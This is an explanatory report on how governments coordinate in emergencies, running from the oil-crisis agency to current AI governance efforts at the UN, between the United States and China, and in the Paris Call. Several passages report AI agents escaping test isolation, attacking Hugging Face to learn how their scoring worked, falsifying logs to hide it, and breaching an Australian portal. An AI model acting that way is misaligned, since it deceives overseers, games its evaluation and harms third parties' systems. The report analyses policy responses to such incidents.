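# Emergency coordination between governments on fast-moving, powerful technologies

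## What an emergency coordination mechanism is and how states make agreements

An emergency coordination mechanism is a standing or improvised arrangement through which governments learn of a shared danger, meet, decide what to do and follow up on the decision. Some mechanisms rest on a treaty and have a permanent staff. Others are just a telephone line between two capitals or an ad hoc meeting called by one head of government. Coordination is hardest for powerful technologies that change quickly, because governments often need years to make a treaty and the technology may have changed substantially by the time the treaty binds them.

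An emergency coordination mechanism has six parts. The trigger is the event or measured threshold that starts it. The convener is the state, official or organisation with the standing to call the others together, and the participants are the governments, and sometimes companies, that take part. The decision rule determines what counts as agreement among them. The output may be a treaty, a joint action, a statement or only an exchange of information. Follow-up is the work of ensuring that participants keep their promises, including verification, which is how they check each other's compliance.

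### An example from oil

Sixteen oil-importing countries built such a mechanism after the oil crisis of 1973. Their treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (published on Likumi.lv, Latvia's online collection of laws), created the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Other members review each country's arrangements every five years, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*.

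Under the treaty, the agency's secretariat makes a finding if the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7 per cent of its daily consumption. A committee of senior officials then has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, must meet within the next 48 hours and decide within 48 more, so the process takes eight days at most. If the Board decides nothing, the emergency measures go ahead, whereas deadlock in most international bodies means that nothing happens. Each country then has 15 days to start cutting its consumption by 7 per cent and sharing oil with the rest. Stopping the measures takes a special majority, which among other conditions needs at least 23 of the 30 countries in the treaty's voting table. A government that thinks the secretariat is acting too slowly can request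 a finding and, if the secretariat makes none within 72 hours, take the matter to the committee itself.

The agency's response to the oil supply disruption of March 2026 involved all six parts. War in the Middle East had broken out on 28 February and cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. The agency's executive director, Fatih Birol, called an extraordinary meeting of the 32 member governments, and a day later, on 11 March, they agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, as the IEA (2026) announced. Follow-up began within days, when the Governing Board met again and the agency published each country's contribution. The contributions totalled 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States. On 7 October, members agreed to speed up the release because about 100 million of the pledged barrels had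 still not reached the market, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026).

Oil is an easy case in one respect. Governments can count barrels, and they agreed on the threshold long before they needed it.

### How states make a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Most of the rules for making one are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which took effect in 1980.

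States first negotiate the agreement. A negotiator normally carries "full powers", a document showing that the state has authorised that person to act for it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document, so they can settle a text on the spot at a summit if they want to.

Adoption fixes the wording of an agreement but does not yet bind any state to it. All the states that took part in drafting must consent to the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule.

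Signing a treaty can be enough to bind a state if the treaty provides for that or the negotiators intended it. But governments often sign subject to ratification. Signing then only obliges the state to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

A signatory agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, usually after its parliament or another domestic body has approved the treaty. The government then deposits a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. At this stage or earlier, a state may add a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state alone. It may not do so if the treaty forbids the reservation or if the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

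A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force, and the treaty itself usually sets the condition for this. The oil agreement needed consent from at least six states holding 60 per cent of the voting weights, and took effect ten days after that. Meeting the condition can take years. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969, and Britain ratified it fairly quickly, in June 1971, but then waited more than eight years for other states before the convention entered into force in January 1980.

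States can avoid waiting for ratification by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally, which means acting as if it were already in force while their legislatures consider it. All signatories of the oil agreement applied it from 18 November 1974, although they had until 1 May 1975 to give their formal consent. The agreement limited provisional application to what each state's existing legislation allowed, so any measure that needed a new domestic law still had to wait for that law.

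The oil treaty also lets its Governing Board make decisions that bind members without further ratification, a shortcut that matters more in an emergency. Governments went through the slow process of ratification once so that they could decide quickly afterwards. To limit the power they gave away, they let a majority apply duties already in the treaty but generally required unanimity for new ones.

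### How a declaration differs

A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically without taking on a legal duty. Whether a text is legally binding depends on what the states intended, not on its title. Under the Vienna Convention, an agreement can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation", so a text titled "declaration" would bind its signatories if they meant international law to govern it, and one titled "charter" might not. Careful drafters make the intention clear through their choice of verbs.

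A declaration needs no ratification, so a government can endorse it the day it is finished, and the next government can drop it just as quickly. A state that ignores a declaration has broken a political promise. Other states may protest or retaliate lawfully, but they cannot hold it responsible for breaching a treaty.

Declarations can still be useful. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposed AI bodies, points out that the norms in declarations are vaguer and harder to enforce than law, but that states do sometimes adopt them. The review also notes that United States policy has drifted away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements, so for some governments the only alternative to a declaration may be no agreement. In this report, hardening means the process by which a non-binding text comes to be enforced, through a later treaty, national law, market access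 or peer pressure. How often this happens is one of the main points in dispute.

### Consensus, majority and veto

Under consensus, a text is adopted if no participant formally objects. This is a little easier to reach than unanimity, which requires every vote cast to be in favour, because a government with doubts can stay silent and later tell its public that it never voted for the text.

Majority voting lets a set share of participants decide for all. The required share may be more than half, and votes may carry different weights. In the oil agreement, each country has three basic votes plus more based on its oil consumption, which gives the United States 45 of the 190 combined votes. An ordinary majority requires 60 per cent of the combined total and half of the basic votes cast. The United States, as the largest consumer, therefore has great influence but cannot block such a decision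 alone.

A veto is the power of one participant to stop a decision that the rest support. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have it on matters of substance. Under consensus or unanimity, every participant effectively has a veto, so the agreed text tends to be only as strong as the least willing participant will accept. Majority voting avoids this, but the outvoted state may not comply, and if that state owns the dangerous technology, the vote has achieved little. This may be why governments so often look for consensus even where they could vote. The Governing Board of the International Energy Agency (IEA) has an elaborate voting table but makes most of its decisions by consensus, according to the IEA's *Structure*.

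### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a timing problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A young technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee, so governments do not know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested, people have arranged their work around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

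*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, gives examples of governments restricting a technology too early and acting too late. American stem-cell research fell behind after a moratorium in 2001, and governments are still struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction. Social media fits the dilemma well, but the stem-cell case fits only loosely, because the pressure for the moratorium came from Christian lobbyists and not from a forecast that turned out wrong.

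Treaty-making makes the dilemma worse. Negotiators write the text with the knowledge they have at the start, but it becomes binding years later, when the technology has moved on and resistance to change has grown. Waiting for better knowledge delays the binding date further. A declaration avoids the delay but creates no legal duty. A treaty can partly solve the problem by leaving later decisions to a standing body, as the oil agreement does, provided that governments will trust such a body with a subject they do not yet understand.

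### Why AI is the current case

Artificial intelligence has most of the features that make coordination hard. It develops quickly and crosses borders easily, and a handful of private companies decide what to build and when to release it. Chesterman calls the international rules for it "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. Attention has grown since. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, tells Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year before.

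One common measure of the technology's pace is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compiles the figures. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, while ratifying a treaty can take two years or more. The trend may not last, and METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so they cannot fully measure the newest systems.

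The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gave governments a concrete incident to consider. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring worked. They also falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to VOA, citing Reuters.

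The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In the week between the end of the attack and that finding, the oil agency would have nearly completed its procedure. But that procedure starts from data that governments already collect, while the essential facts about this attack were held by two companies.

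### Five positions

Five positions on what governments should do recur in the debate.

- Supporters of a meeting of all states want the United Nations to bring every government together, as it did with Barbados at the Bridgetown summit that WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) covered, because the risks cross every border.
- Supporters of a small-group agreement would start with the few states and companies that hold frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and build on steps such as the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026.
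- Others would prepare texts, contacts and procedures now and expect real agreement only after a crisis, on the ground that major institutions have seldom come about without one.
- Advocates of a binding treaty want it before any crisis, because the first serious one may do harm that no later agreement can repair.
- Opponents of a new international mechanism hold that national regulation, existing institutions and existing international law can do the work.

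They disagree about how fast governments can agree without a shock, and whether an AI danger can have a trigger as clear as a 7 per cent loss of oil supply. They also disagree about who must take part, whether one unwilling state should be able to block the rest, and whether a non-binding text can become binding before it is needed.

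## The case for a meeting of all states under the United Nations

Supporters of a meeting of all states focus first on countries that use AI but do not build it. They argue that AI risks cross borders, that governments will not feel bound by rules they did not help write, and that countries without AI laboratories suffer harms they cannot assess. The best-known advocates are António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, whose term ends in December 2026, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados.

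### Why every country

Criminals in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third, and an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can reach computers almost anywhere. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an international agreement, concludes that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without cooperating with others. This is a good argument for cooperation but a weaker one for including every state, because if two or three countries host nearly all the dangerous models, an agreement among them would protect the rest as well.

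Supporters also argue that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and that a government has little reason to enforce rules that others wrote without consulting it. Mottley complains that small countries often get no say in rules that apply to them, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's news service carried by allAfrica. Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Leaving countries out matters more if the technology spreads, since a country with no frontier laboratory today could host one later or run a copy of a model published elsewhere. But governments don't always defy rules they had no say in. Exporters routinely follow foreign regulators' product standards so that they can sell in those markets.

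The argument about harm has more evidence behind it. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters on 20 November 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and similar emergencies, while low-income countries have only six. He took the figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Some of the gap exists because the World Bank classes about three times as many countries as high-income as it does low-income. But there are about 25 low-income countries, so with six teams among them, most must have none, and an international warning would reach governments that have no team to act on it.

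Many countries also cannot test the models they import, and language makes this problem worse. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on 22 November about building countries' AI capacity. According to allAfrica, AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore fail the same test in a creole. The panel's brief recommends that countries test systems in their own languages. An agreement among only the few states with large laboratories would do little to fix these faults, because the people who can spot them live in other countries.

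Some supporters are concerned about harms unrelated to hacking or loss of control. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, point out that AI data centres already use more electricity than entire countries and deplete water in regions with droughts. They want a more inclusive global dialogue partly because these harms often fall on the most vulnerable people. That is a fair reason to give those people a voice, but the harms build up slowly, and an emergency mechanism isn't the obvious tool for addressing them.

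### What the UN has set up

All UN members have already agreed on one text about AI, the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024. A year later Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called it the first universal agreement on AI governance. He said the UN's work on AI would rest on policy, science and capacity.

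The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has members from different regions and disciplines, and their job is to replace hype and fear with evidence that governments can share, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. That day, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel will need them because the companies hold most of the information about the newest models. In an emergency, the panel could give governments an account of the facts that does not come from a rival state or the company responsible. But it would have to work much faster than it does now. It published its brief on capacity two months after its first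 one, and governments facing something like the Hugging Face break-in would want answers within days.

The UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a policy forum open to every country, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres opened the meeting by describing AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He probably meant meetings devoted to AI, since every UN member had a part in the compact. Read that way, the figure fits the UN estimate, cited by Chesterman, that about a hundred countries are outside the main AI initiatives. The UN can therefore bring these countries into talks on AI, which no other AI forum has done on this scale.

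The UN took nearly 22 months after the adoption of the compact to hold the first session of the Dialogue. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubled five times in that period.

The Security Council can act much faster than this, and its decisions can bind all UN members. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed it on the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026). Guterres has also addressed the Council on the threat that AI poses to international peace and security. But only 15 states sit on the Council, so it excludes most of the countries that supporters of inclusion want involved. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can also each veto any Council order on AI.

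### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September, two days before that briefing, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal to companies and governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal refers to AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

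They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability, such as being able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help.

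That last request outlines an emergency mechanism, with the threshold as its trigger and the new institution as its convener. It has no decision rule, and nobody has yet said what the states would do once they had met. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the signatories also left the thresholds undefined, so governments would have to negotiate them. By contrast, the founders of the International Energy Agency agreed on their threshold, the data behind it and a timetable measured in days before they needed them.

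The call commits its signatories to little. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. They ask companies for mandatory testing, but a company can't impose a mandate on its competitors, and no government promises in the text to impose one. Støre has been more ambitious in public, comparing the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, but the signatories have not said whether anyone would inspect an AI laboratory.

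Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the other 21 came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. More than half of the countries were European. None was low-income, and none was in Latin America or the Caribbean, so the countries with the weakest defences were largely missing from an appeal made partly on their behalf. Other leaders could still endorse the text, and 32 states, about one in six UN members, and the European Commission had done so by 20 November, according to Global Issues.

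The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. France has its own appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Two overlapping appeals within a few months show that many governments want to act, but they also divide the attention of countries with few diplomats.

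Guterres welcomed the Finland-Norway call on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution that could convene states. He had argued throughout September that the danger was urgent. On 16 September he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, with climate change and deepening inequality, according to Asianet Newsable.

### The Bridgetown summit

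The United Nations and Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, nine weeks after the call's launch. Gill said the summit would build on the attention AI had received at the General Assembly in September.

The UN expected some 150 participants at the Bridgetown meeting, in person and online, according to Global Issues. They were to include members of the scientific panel, leaders of AI companies and safety institutes, and Norwegian and Finnish ministers. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts, who may not have spoken for their government. With 150 participants, the meeting cannot have included delegations from all 193 UN members. It was about how to involve every state, and the meeting of all states that supporters want has not yet taken place.

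The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, expecting calls to action and pledges instead, and they kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Both choices made the meeting easier to arrange, since governments can spend months on the wording of a joint text and a single delegation can hold it up. As a result, however, nobody who attended took on a new obligation.

Guterres made a stronger request in his summit address than at the closing press conference. In the address, he asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management that includes all countries and has independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the press conference, he described the call from Bridgetown as one for member states to "begin discussions" on such a framework. Governments could satisfy the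 second request with a single meeting and still be far from having a framework by November 2027.

The framework Guterres described would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support to help every country put these into practice. According to WAM, he wants countries' assessments to be comparable and their terminology to match, but does not want one model for all countries. Comparable assessments would matter in an emergency, because if one government warns that an AI model has become dangerous, others can act on the warning only if they understand what that government measured and how. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries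 could learn from each other's accidents. The world learned about the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish what they knew.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which the hosts mainly urge governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed that countries in a region share a pool of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, so that each would have a basic level of computing power. Guterres had already proposed a global fund for AI capacity with about $3 billion in initial pledges. The declaration names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Without money, the call does little for the countries that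 have six response teams among them.

Another difficulty with the one-year deadline is that Guterres won't be in office for most of that year. Member states had not yet selected his successor at the time of the summit. He said he would advise that person to make AI a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. A Secretary-General cannot order governments to negotiate, so the proposal depends heavily on whether his successor cares about it as much as he does.

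### Without Washington or Beijing

The main objection is that neither the United States nor China has committed to any of this. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a promise from either government after the summit. It also noted that Gill, who helped organise the summit, had written with Renata Dwan that both countries had stayed out of earlier central initiatives on AI safety. The US administration has preferred voluntary promises from American companies. Guterres's warnings in September came just after President Trump had played down the risk, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026).

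Guterres's own remarks support part of the critics' case. He said in Bridgetown that two countries and a limited number of companies can turn AI into a weapon, and that power is moving from states to a few companies and people. If he is right, more than 180 governments could agree on a framework and still have no control over the systems that worry them most.

Supporters reply that the framework would be useful even if the two powers stayed away. Gill describes it as something that countries "can then use to build up their own national AI safety infrastructure", rather than a treaty or regulation. A group of Caribbean or African governments could agree on common tests, share the results and train response teams without permission from Washington or Beijing. This is a good answer for preparation but a poor one for prevention, because outsiders can test a model after its release but need either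 the developer's consent or a law in the developer's home country to examine it beforehand.

Supporters also point to the power of buyers. Macron argued in his message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. In reply to an interviewer's questions, Mottley said that a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that she wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government block the laboratory's models in an emergency. She wants the switch to be a condition of sale. The European Union could probably win such terms by itself, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, could hardly do so, which gives small states a practical reason to bargain together.

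Buyers' power, however, applies only to products that companies want to sell, which is a serious limit in emergencies. A country can't stop an accident inside a laboratory abroad by refusing to buy a product. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came out of OpenAI's own testing, which no customer's contract covered.

Others object that a universal agreement would take too long. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating one takes years, and that companies can carry on undisturbed in the meantime. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws now, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons support his point about timing. Governments extended them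 until 2028 shortly before the Bridgetown summit, although Guterres has long wanted a ban.

Supporters can answer that they are asking for a framework, which needs no ratification, and that governments could plausibly finish one in a year if they kept it general. But such a framework has no enforcement of its own. Each government would have to put it into national law and apply that law to the companies it can regulate, and the two governments that can regulate the most important companies have not joined.

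## The case for starting with the few states and companies that hold the technology

Two countries and a few companies control the most advanced AI systems. This troubles supporters of a UN meeting, but it is also the basis of the case for a small-group agreement. Supporters of that approach argue that an agreement between the United States, China and the leading developers on how to test these systems and when to shut them down would cover most of the danger. They also expect it to come sooner than a broader one, because every extra government brings more demands and, under consensus, another veto.

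### The idea behind small groups

Moisés Naím, then editor of *Foreign Policy* magazine, made the best-known case for small groups in a 2009 essay, *Minilateralism*. He wanted governments to stop seeking deals among nearly 200 countries and instead bring together the smallest number that could have the largest possible effect on a problem. He put that number at 21 for nuclear proliferation and about 20 for climate change, because the 20 biggest polluters produced three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions.

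By the same reasoning, coordination on frontier AI could require as few as two governments, the United States and China. But the number of countries is a poor guide to how hard it will be to agree, and twenty friendly governments might well agree faster than these two. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

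The economist William Nordhaus made a scholarly case for small groups in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so each government has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his economic model, agreements without penalties achieved very little, but even a low tariff brought in many countries if the carbon price was modest.

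An AI club could use similar pressure, since its members would control things that outsiders want, such as advanced chips and access to large markets. This pressure is harder to apply to a superpower. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons, so it could only offer to relax those limits in return for cooperation on safety. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

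### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the United States took about four months to go from a promise of talks to a named arrangement. In May 2026, after Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for warnings about incidents.

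The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. But China's statement of 26 September calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, September 2026).

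The difference in names could be harmless, but the two governments would need to make clear that the channel also covers accidents with today's AI, because many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human.

The channel is meant for the two governments to warn each other, but they have not agreed on which incidents would justify a warning, and neither has said what a warning would contain or what would happen after it. The announcement also did not oblige either side to send one.

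In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two sides expected to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The exchange on testing would go well beyond a hotline, because each government would learn what the other considers dangerous. Almost seven weeks after the two countries announced the channel, Bessent said they were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

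Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two sides' accounts of what they said about AI differ in scope. Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua and carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. He did not mention weapons in that passage. A commitment on military decisions would be significant, but no one could rely on it until both governments described it the same way.

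The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. Two months earlier, in September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He was under pressure from growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. KJZZ noted that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

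It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. The presidents discussed AI that month, but press coverage of Shenzhen does not describe a separate session in which officials compared incidents or testing methods. Experts interviewed by VOA before the summit would have welcomed even a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks, but the public statements from Shenzhen contain no evidence of one.

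The progress also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A channel also has to work under their successors and when the leaders are not on speaking terms. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

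### What a working channel would need

Comparisons between the planned channel and the "red telephone", a popular name for the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, are slightly misleading. A president usually knows when his own forces have fired a missile, but he may not know that a company's AI agent has broken into a foreign computer.

Each government would therefore need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, as Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA. Companies would also have to monitor their agents closely enough to notice an escape while a warning could still help. OpenAI's delay over the Hugging Face attack showed that a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

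The governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. If they set it too low, officials would soon ignore the messages, and if they set it too high, warnings would come only after the damage. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

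Triolo's version would not require the United States or China to warn a third country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, and a channel meant for break-ins in the United States and China might not cover an incident like that.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can usually admit to an accident with little harm to itself, and a prompt admission could stop the other side from mistaking it for an attack and retaliating. A government that ordered an attack has strong reason to lie about it, so a channel is much less useful in that case. Sisson added that news of incidents affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Less serious cases could stay with technical staff, whom Triolo would place in existing AI safety institutions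 or in new regulatory bodies.

The hardest requirement may be protecting sensitive information. A detailed warning could reveal what an unreleased model can do or which security hole it used, and the recipient could exploit either. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides handled this problem. They could limit the first message to what the agent has reached, how to recognise it and whether its developer has stopped it. That would be enough for a hospital or bank to defend itself, and would reveal little about how the model works.

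### The Paris Call

France has tried a broader group that includes companies as full participants. On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video, for a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, the meeting continued contacts that political leaders and AI executives had made on 17 June at the Evian summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies.

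The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, with representatives of the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Altman, Amodei and the researcher Yoshua Bengio also took part. Bessent attended for the United States, but his government did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, Stanciuc reported the next day in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

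Official lists of the first signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The statement was still open to endorsements, according to the Canadian page, which may explain the extra states but not the missing company. By 23 November Macron's count of national leaders had reached 18, double the number on the Dutch list.

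The wording also differs between versions. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. But independent evaluation was the only method the signatories agreed on for checking whether others were keeping their promises.

Their three main commitments were to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; and to put those findings in a shared public repository. Governments with no testing staff of their own could then compare models without repeating every test.

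The second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to refuse. They also promised mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which foreign buyers have no power to stop. Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

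The third commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. Signatories want to classify incidents the same way and share timely information about serious ones, including signs that serious harm may be coming. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, who could be a valuable source when a company is slow to report. A mechanism for cooperation would matter most in an emergency, but the signatories agreed only to explore whether one would help.

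The French communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk either, so each company can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, had no quarrel with the contents but doubted that companies would comply without regulators to follow up. "Because it hasn't worked before," he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

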